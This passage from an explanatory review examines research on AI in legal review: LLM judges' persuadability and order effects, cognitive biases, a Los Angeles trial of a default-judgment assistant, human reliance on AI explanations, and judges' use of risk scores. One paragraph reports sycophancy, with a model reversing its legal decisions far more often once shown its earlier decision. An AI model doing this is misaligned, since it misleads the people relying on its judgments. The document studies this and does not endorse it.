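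A system had to name the charge, the outcome and the sentence. The researchers then checked which of the three judgments its result was closest to. They scored 128 of the cases.

| System | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
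| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail by being too rigid and open models by relying on unsupported grounds. This pattern fits Posner's results, but for the commercial models it is based on few cases. GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, seven of them rigid, and the four commercial models together made 53, of which 39 were rigid. The open models made rigid errors at least as often as the commercial ones, and usually more often, but they also made many more errors of the other kind.

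The comparison uses only the outcome and the length of the sentence, so a system gets full credit even if it reaches the court's result by bad reasoning. It also assumes that the court was right. GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly high given how much discretion judges have. The researchers replaced people's names and withheld the outcomes, but recordings of these cases were public, so the models may have recognised some of them.

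Splitting the task by element helped the weaker models. Tu and colleagues built a system around Qwen3.8-27B in which a separate agent establishes the facts for each element of the offence, and another then applies the law using notes on how courts have treated similar circumstances. The share of results closest to the court's rose from 54.7% to 85.2%. Removing the element-by-element structure shifted the errors towards unsupported grounds, while removing the notes shifted them towards rigidity.

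### Does the answer stay the same when the law and the facts do?

A court should reach the same result whichever side's brief it reads first. When a legal question has no agreed answer, this stability is one of the few things researchers can measure.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much a model acting as judge is swayed by which model argues each side. It uses 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of the same or other models acted as judge. Advocates were randomly assigned to parties, so each would win about half the time if only the merits mattered. For two advocates that meet *n* times and win *m₁* and *m₂* of those cases, persuadability is |*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*. This is 0 for a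 judge that the advocates don't affect at all, and 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases.

Every model acting as judge could be persuaded to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and just over 90% of cases against GPT-4o, the weakest. It won between 66% and 79% of them when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1.

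Some openness to persuasion is desirable, because a judge who never responds to a good argument isn't giving the parties a hearing. Experienced judges had also disagreed on these cases, and Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges in the same way. The figures therefore don't show that models are easier to sway than people.

The effect of argument order is a clearer problem, since the order has no legal relevance. Swapping the parties' positions in the prompt changed the winner in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in up to 18% for the other large commercial models. For GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the winner changed in 58% of cases. That model had looked like one of the hardest to persuade, apparently only because it couldn't tell the arguments apart.

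Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided arguments, which are closer to a default case like the one about the debt. Each model first decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument only for the side it had decided against. Twelve of the 20 set-ups changed their decision at least 70% of the time, while the large commercial models changed theirs in 7% to 19% of cases. But the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget rose from 11% to 55% when the prompt also included the model's earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. A clerk who argues with a model about its first answer may therefore learn little if the model changes that answer.

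**Order of evidence.** *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the order varied. The models rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) after reading both parts, and in half of the trials they also gave a rating after the first part. An earlier study had given the same cases to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

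| | Innocence last | Guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, with an earlier rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, with an earlier rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, with an earlier rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Bessis and colleagues found that people and models all gave more weight to whatever came last. This order effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or people, which suggests that newer models may do better still. Asking for an intermediate rating made the effect larger in every group, which matters for courts that have software screen a case early and then assess it again when more evidence arrives. Telling GPT-4o to work slowly and thoroughly reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but they found no instruction that reliably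 removed the effect in both models.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) ran short scenarios ten times each on five models from 2025: two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points in the human benchmark. They awarded employees 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark.

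An expert witness's university affected the models' ratings less than people's. When the expert came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models' rated likelihood of a death sentence changed by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for people. A defendant's occupation had no consistent effect. These comparisons are rough because the human figures come from other studies with different scenarios. Ten runs are also few when answers vary so widely. Gemini's awards for the same discrimination claim ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

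A model may also interpret a rule differently when it is given other rules at the same time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 57 rules of conduct that OpenAI had written for its own models. The models judged whether 500 exchanges between a user and an AI broke these rules, first taking each rule alone and then the whole set at once.

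For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly between judging the rule alone and judging all 57 together. The models were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. In one exchange, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged all 57. The overall verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Having the models go through the rules one by one in a single answer reduced the contradictions for three models and increased them for two.

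Lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it, so a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Liao and colleagues object that the models make these adjustments without saying so, whereas a statute or a court would normally state that one rule limits another. Their test doesn't establish which reading is correct, and the separate verdicts may sometimes have been too strict.

Conduct rules for chatbots are also vaguer than most statutes, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a rule like the four-year limit. A court could easily test this by running the same default files twice, once with a separate query for each requirement and once with the whole checklist in a single prompt, and comparing how many defects each version finds. If models are more lenient with the full checklist, the single prompt would let more defective claims through.

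## Do human reviewers catch AI's wrong classifications?

Courts approve defective claims even without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County granted to debt buyers in cases filed in 2023 and 2024. The court should have refused 4% of them, for example because the buyer sued too late or did not prove that it owned the debt. It should have reduced the amount in 10%, and in 32% it should have made the buyer correct its papers first.

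Court staff have little chance of catching such defects. They receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen conditions. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases. If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would grant 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse. But that rate comes from only seven or eight cases out of 188, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

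These figures also depend on who decides what counts as a defect. A lawyer on the team trained law students to apply written guidelines, which the team had developed with the court's judges and research attorneys. Three students labelled each file separately, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority decided. The students agreed 88% of the time about the date of the last payment. Chance would have produced about 70% agreement, because most claims are in order. If the students made mistakes independently, 88% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 6% of the time and the majority about 1%. But if all three misunderstood the same thing, such as whether a cancelled late fee is a payment, the agreement rate would not reveal the mistake.

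### From a scanned file to a recommendation

Worledge and colleagues then built the Default Assistant, which checks seven elements. The request must not exceed what the complaint claimed. The complaint must include a document showing that the debtor agreed to the debt, and someone with personal knowledge of the records must have signed a sworn declaration. The file must also support four facts: the date of the last payment, the debtor's address, the charge-off balance (what the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt) and the chain of title (who has owned the debt since). The last-payment element includes the four-year limit. Most elements consist of several smaller questions, and an element fails if any answer is no.

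Text recognition first converts the scanned pages into text and preserves the tables. For each question, a search picks the most relevant pages, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, extracts the quotations and tables it needs. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the file, replaces the model's wording with the exact wording it finds, and discards any extract it can't find. After this check, the model writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation based on the remaining extracts. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

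This order of steps protects strongly against invented quotations but less against the three errors in the debt case. If the search missed page 41 or the model counted the cancelled fee as a payment, the quotations would still be genuine. A misread date would also pass, because the software compares it with the same misread text. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used for development.

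They also tested whether the assistant treats defendants differently depending on their names. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, using names that suggest different races and genders. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test covered only the assistant's answers, so names could still influence a reviewer.

### What the trial found

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session. They first had 80 minutes of training, which the team had designed with a research attorney from the court. A random draw decided who would use the assistant. The two groups sat in separate rooms with the same checklist and access to the case files. Each student reviewed 12 files, with at most ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the software recorded the unfinished elements as satisfied. The analysis covers 204 reviews with the assistant and 204 without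 it.

The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per element by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The time for all seven elements in a file fell from about 5¾ minutes to 4¼.

| Element | Accuracy without AI | AI alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
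| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the first three elements. Most of the time savings came on elements where the evidence is scattered over many pages, so finding a fact takes much longer than checking it. Students with the assistant also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven elements, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. In BenGER, by contrast, people with AI only matched the leading models.

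The results were fairly similar in an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which had 217 reviews in each group. The gain was 4.9 points and the time saving was the same.

The published accuracy, precision and recall figures are detailed enough to work out which kinds of error disappeared. The average gain alone doesn't show this. In the next table, a missed defect is an element that a student accepted although it failed, and a wrong rejection is one that a student rejected although it passed.

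| Element | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI | Wrong rejections without AI | Wrong rejections with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
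| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

With the assistant, errors fell from 167 to 91, and 68 of the 76 errors avoided were wrong rejections. So the assistant mainly stopped students from objecting to claims that were in order, which helps debt buyers. Students also found eight more defects with it, six of them where the request went beyond the complaint. Of the most serious defects, those that should defeat the whole claim, students found 8 of 11 without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it.

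### The same accuracy can hide very different behaviour

None of these figures shows how far the students deferred to the assistant. For a yes-or-no decision, the relationship between accuracy and deference is

T = a·c + (1 − a)·r

Here T is the accuracy of the person working with the AI, a is the accuracy of the AI alone, c is the share of right AI outputs that end in a right decision, and r is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person corrects.

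For the last-payment element, T is 0.88 and a is 0.87, so 0.88 = 0.87c + 0.13r. Many pairs of c and r satisfy this equation. In 100 reviews, the assistant would be right 87 times and wrong 13 times. Students could reach 88 right decisions by accepting all 87 right recommendations and correcting one of the wrong ones. They could also reach 88 by correcting all 13 wrong recommendations and overruling 12 right ones.

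| Right outputs accepted (c) | Wrong outputs corrected (r) | Decisions that follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 99 in 100 |
| 95% | 41% | 90 in 100 |
| 90% | 75% | 82 in 100 |
| 86% | 100% | 75 in 100 |

All four rows give the same accuracy. In the first, the reviewer approves almost everything the assistant produces. In the last, she catches all of its errors but trusts it too little. A court that knows only T and a can't tell which kind of reviewer it has.

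Worledge and colleagues therefore measured reliance separately. For each element, they took the cases where the assistant's recommendation was wrong and compared how many the assisted students got right with how many the unaided students got right. If the assistant is wrong in 20 reviews, and the assisted students get 12 of them right while the unaided students get 15 right, the difference of three is over-reliance.

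The assisted students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they generally got somewhat fewer of these cases right than the unaided students did, with a difference of only a few cases per element. The assistant was often right where unaided students were wrong, and assisted students usually followed it, so the gains outweighed the losses.

The students must have rejected some of the assistant's recommendations, because its accuracy figures imply about 104 wrong ones across the seven elements and the students made only 91 errors. If they corrected more than half of the wrong recommendations, at most 51 of their errors came from following the assistant. They would have made the other 40 or so by overruling it when it was right, which would be about 3% of its right recommendations.

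The counts combine two kinds of wrong recommendation, only one of which harms the debtor. A wrong "satisfied" is probably harder to catch than a wrong "not satisfied". When the assistant wrongly says "not satisfied" because it found no evidence of a date, the reviewer knows what to look for. But if it wrongly says "satisfied" and gives two genuine quotations, as it might for the March 2019 date in the debt case, she has no particular reason to keep reading.

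### What the court's own record changes

The audit included 92 files sampled from requests for default judgment, which the court could have refused. It refused none on the elements in the audit, although six had major defects. The other 96 files can't be used to study refusals, because the team chose them from judgments the court had granted. Six cases are few, and a court that normally caught one major defect in three would still miss all six about 9% of the time. The audit also applied the court's list of requirements from September 2025, and the court may have been less strict when it received these cases.

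Even so, the unaided students were much stricter than the court. They found 67 of the 89 defects, partly because they had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't provide. Comparing the assistant with these students may therefore understate how many more defects it would find than the court does now.

In a court that rejects almost nothing, the main benefit in the trial, fewer wrong rejections, would largely disappear, because the court already makes few of them. Accuracy would also be a misleading measure of progress. A reviewer who marked every element as satisfied would have made 89 errors in the trial, two fewer than the students with the assistant, while finding no defects. The court should instead measure the share of defects its staff find and the number of sound claims they delay. In the trial, the students with the assistant found 84% of the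 defects, and about half of their rejections were wrong.

A fair test at the court would compare current practice, the checklist alone, and the checklist with the assistant. Otherwise the assistant could get credit for improvements that come from the checklist.

The trial leaves other questions open too. Research attorneys handle hundreds of these files and may spot an odd entry faster than students do, or check less because the work has become routine. They have about four minutes per file, close to the average time students took with the assistant but well below the trial's ten-minute limit. Tired staff with a queue of files may also click on fewer quotations than students who had just finished their training. A four-hour session also can't show whether people stop checking after months of mostly correct recommendations.

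A newer model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4.1, but as many could still reach the court if reviewers get used to the model being right and correct a smaller share of its errors. If an assistant is wrong 7% of the time and reviewers correct 55% of its errors, about 3% of decisions are wrong because of it. The result is the same if the assistant is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers correct 20% of its errors.

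Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), the team is now piloting and evaluating the assistant there, funded by a type of grant that lasts up to three years.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

The assistant shows quotations because earlier research suggested that written reasons alone can make people accept wrong answers more often. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Because people chose between two answers,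 the results give c and r directly.

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted (c) | Wrong AI answers rejected (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they rejected wrong answers barely more often than when they saw only the answer. Rejection rates were low in all conditions because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

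The formula shows why a court might still choose to give people both sources and an explanation, even though they then accept 77% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 68% for sources alone. If the AI is right half of the time, sources alone give the best overall accuracy, 52.6% against 51.5% for the combination. The two are equal when the AI is right about 57% of the time, and above that point the combination is more accurate overall. When the AI is right 93% of the time, which is about the Default Assistant's average, the combination gives 75.9% accuracy against 70.5% for sources alone. The combination could still be the wrong choice for a court whose main worry is the rare defective claim.

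Sources also help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because people who check sources differ from those who don't. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that sources can make an answer seem more credible, which may mislead people who never read them.

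People may check the evidence more often when it is easy to reach. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had people check factual claims with an AI that let them click to open passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. The Default Assistant's highlighted pages are closer to Warren's design than to the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks in the two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. Warren also found that people used the evidence less when they had a written explanation, but returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed.

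Visible flaws in an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 83% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent but only 70% when it contradicted itself. A model that writes more coherent explanations could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to notice.

Checkable evidence can also mislead people who do read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the texts it cited, judged whether those texts supported the answer, and made a final choice. (The Los Angeles students saw the recommendation from the start, and this difference in timing may affect reliance.) Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

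Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to fill in every term of the formula. The AI was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended with the right answer in 90% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they were right in 83% of cases overall (0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.34 = 0.83). Chanda and colleagues also report that physicians resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. This is higher than 34% because it includes only the 48 cases in which the physician's first answer was right. In the other 44 cases with a wrong AI answer, the physician was also wrong at first, and none ended in a right answer.

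In those 48 cases, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 when they thought none of the cited texts supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the judgments of support weren't randomly assigned. Some physicians may have found a text supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Still, the pattern fits the familiar mistake of treating a text on the right subject as proof of the answer.

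A quotation from a court file is often easier to check. If the question is whether the complaint gives a date, a reviewer can answer it by looking at the highlighted date. The cancelled late fee is more like the medical examples, because the entry is genuine and concerns the right account but doesn't show that the debtor paid anything.

Warnings and extra steps seem to be weaker remedies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people estimated numbers and answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. It concludes that warnings change people's awareness more than their behaviour. Measures that make advice harder to follow change how much people rely on it, but don't help them tell good advice from bad. In the formula, r rises and c falls.

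None of this proves that the quotations kept over-reliance low in Los Angeles. The trial compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had none of it, so it can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations.

### Is an explanation enough for legal review?

Herrmann and Breitinger (2026) argue in *KI in der Rechtsprüfung* that explainable AI alone is not enough for legal review. They write that most of its methods provide technical transparency, such as marking the words that influenced a result, whereas a legal justification must show how the facts fit into the steps the law prescribes. They give the example of a system that correctly finds that a suspect took someone else's property but never checks whether he intended to keep it. The result sounds plausible, and highlighting the words about the taking would make it more convincing.

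They propose a list of requirements instead. The system should set out each legal step explicitly and use a language model only for individual steps. It should name the rule, its elements and any disputed points, and show alternative answers where the law allows more than one reading. A log should record the inputs, sources and decision at each step so an outsider can check them later. Somebody must be responsible for setting and changing the standards.

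The Default Assistant already does much of the first part, because it divides the review into elements and answers a separate question at each step, but it doesn't present alternatives. Its output is "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so a reviewer wouldn't learn that one reading of "payment" includes the cancelled fee and another excludes it. If she saw both readings, she would know that she has a legal question to decide, which she can't learn from a highlighted quotation.

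Nobody has tested whether the catalogue improves decisions. With four minutes per file, staff might soon ignore alternatives if they appeared for every element. Showing them only where courts or lawyers disagree would be more practical, but the software would have to recognise those disagreements reliably.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* is more pessimistic, arguing that fabricated content and over-reliance reinforce each other, so that human oversight risks remaining a formality. In the Los Angeles trial, students using an assistant designed for checking corrected most of its mistakes, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The trial is less reassuring about tools that provide fluent text without a way to check it.

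### When a checklist becomes software

To build the assistant, Worledge and colleagues had to turn the court's practice into fixed questions, search queries and instructions for the model. This makes the practice visible and consistent, but also harder to change. They call this risk technological lock-in, an idea from legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warned in 2019 that dependence on complex software can slow the development of law in courts.

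Suppose the judges decide that a cancelled fee no longer counts as a payment. A short memo might be enough for human reviewers, but with the assistant, somebody also has to rewrite the instructions, relabel the affected test files, and check that other answers haven't become worse. The labels for the 188 audited files took about 130 hours (three people at 14 minutes each per file), and changing one element would require only part of that. But a court without its own developers might postpone even a small change, or never ask for it.

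The design reduces the problem somewhat, because developers can add, edit or remove one element with little effect on the others, but Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a full solution. They also make a good argument that software could have the opposite effect. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would make manual review more work. If software saves staff time, the court could adopt a stricter standard that it would otherwise have to reject as too much work.

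Herrmann and Breitinger go further and ask why legislators don't write laws that machines can interpret from the start. They argue that a law too unclear for software to apply may itself be defective. Writing laws for machines could work for a four-year limit. It is less attractive where a legislature chose an open term so that courts could adapt it to unforeseen cases, because coding the term would fix one reading in advance. As a partial safeguard, their catalogue has a body of experts in charge of the standards and a record of every change. A judge could then at least find out who decided that a cancelled fee counts as a payment, and when.

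## Do judges follow algorithmic recommendations?

The students in Los Angeles used their assistant for a single session, but some American judges have received algorithmic advice for much longer. Criminal courts adopted risk scores before language models existed. Virginia introduced one for sentencing in 2003, and in 2011 Kentucky began requiring one for every pretrial release decision.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to do something such as miss a court date or commit another crime. Most scores in use add up points for a few recorded facts, such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in Wisconsin's *Loomis* ruling, seems to work similarly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and cites AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for the pretrial ones. The AUC is the probability that a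 score ranks a random person who goes on to offend above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Predicting conduct is a different task from subsumption. A risk score gives the judge one fact to weigh, and she still has to decide what the law allows or requires. She may have good reasons to depart even from an accurate score, since a sentence also serves to punish and deter, whereas a clerk who overrides a correct finding about the four-year limit makes a mistake. The judge also sees things the score leaves out, such as remorse, while the clerk and the software read the same file. Both differences probably make risk scores easier to resist than a classification supported by quotations, so findings about risk scores apply only partly to subsumption.

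### One judge in Wisconsin

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. At the first hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. For a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It contained six-level scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime, and an overall recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. Its inputs were age and criminal history, not race or gender.

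The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Most of the agreement in the other roughly 70% would have happened even if the judge had not seen the PSA. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. On balance, it changed the decision in fewer than one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it.

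It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as wrong if the defendant then commits a new crime, and cash bail as wrong if the defendant would not have committed one on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because defendants given cash bail did not get a signature bond.

Random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, the judge gives 600 of them a signature bond, and 150 of those commit a new crime while 450 do not. With the PSA, the judge gives 580 a signature bond, and 140 commit a new crime while 440 do not. Because assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. With the PSA, 10 fewer of these people get one, so 10 more receive cash bail needlessly. The PSA therefore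 prevents 10 wrong releases but causes 10 needless bail decisions, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. This method gives the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total in either group.

In the real data, showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the overall error rate or either type of error, for men or women, or for white or non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older open language model given the same inputs. It was therefore reasonable for the judge to ignore much of the advice. Even the best rule the researchers found, which showed the PSA only when several risk factors were high, lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

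These results are interim, and the trial's design is a more basic limitation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that only one judge took part and that the PSA appeared only in even-numbered cases. A judge who gets a score in every second case may ignore it to treat everyone alike, but might rely on it more if it came with every file.

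Raji and Liu model this by letting the chance that a judge follows contrary advice rise with exposure:

J = b + a·e

Suppose a judge follows the score with probability b + ae, where b is the chance of following it with no earlier exposure, a is the effect of exposure, and e is the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score. Suppose also that the score recommends cash bail in 30 of every 100 cases where the judge would have chosen a signature bond, and never the reverse. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.4, a judge who sees the score half of the time follows it in 30% of those 30 cases and changes 9 decisions. A judge who always sees it follows it in 50% and changes 15. A trial like the one in Dane County would therefore measure 9 changed decisions, while a court that adopted the score for every case would get 15.

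The trial could instead overstate the effect of full adoption if judges tire of warnings and respond less as they see more defendants labelled high-risk. In simulations based on the Dane County data, varying how often each judge saw the score changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These simulations show what could happen if judges behaved as assumed, not that the judge in the trial behaved that way.

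The trial's researchers tested whether a score in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test only varied the order of the cases. The share of cases with a score stayed at one half, so the test could not detect whether a judge reacted to that share. They propose recruiting many judges and varying how often each one receives the score.

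### Virginia, Kentucky and 22 other studies

Statewide records cover more judges but lack random assignment. Virginia's risk score was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges there often departed from its recommendations, and that its influence declined over time. Lenient departures were associated with a defendant's age, marital status and employment. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the score alone would explain.

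Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. The reoffending estimate assumes that the people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score missed, the true increase would be larger.

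The decline in Virginia is evidence against the fear that people check a tool's output less as they get used to it, but that could still happen with other tools. A judge may lose interest in a number that rarely adds to what she knows, but come to depend on software that saves her an hour of reading.

Kentucky's judges followed recommendations even less. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, report that the state's score recommended immediate release without a money deposit for 90% of defendants. The rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

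A small overall change can hide a large effect in close cases. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions, Albright (2019) found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely for defendants near the cut-off. She also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The analysis that Green and Chen cite found no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky, but the two results are not directly comparable because Albright compared override rates, while that analysis measured the change in the overall gap.

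Some judges are also better at overriding than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who had violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict whether they would misbehave. A court that told all its judges to follow the score would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones.

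The largest pooled estimate comes from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019). Where courts used risk assessment, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. That is debatable for incarceration, since 37% lower odds would reduce a rate of 50% to about 39%. A stronger reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk score may introduce other reforms in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison would then attribute the effects of all of them to the score.

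Whether judges should follow algorithmic recommendations more often depends on how good the tool is. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The real judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The Dane County score, by contrast, performed worse than the judge who received it.

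### What wrong advice does in the laboratory

Researchers can't deliberately give a real judge false scores, but they can give them to volunteers in experiments. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate the guilt of three defendants as high, medium or low. An invented AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as either high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, and the other half gave their judgment first.

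| Experiment with 150 people | AI first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases, AI right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong AI rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The first row shows that wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy. The people in the right-hand column had not yet seen the AI's rating, so the row doesn't show that deciding first protects the final decision. After they saw the rating, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

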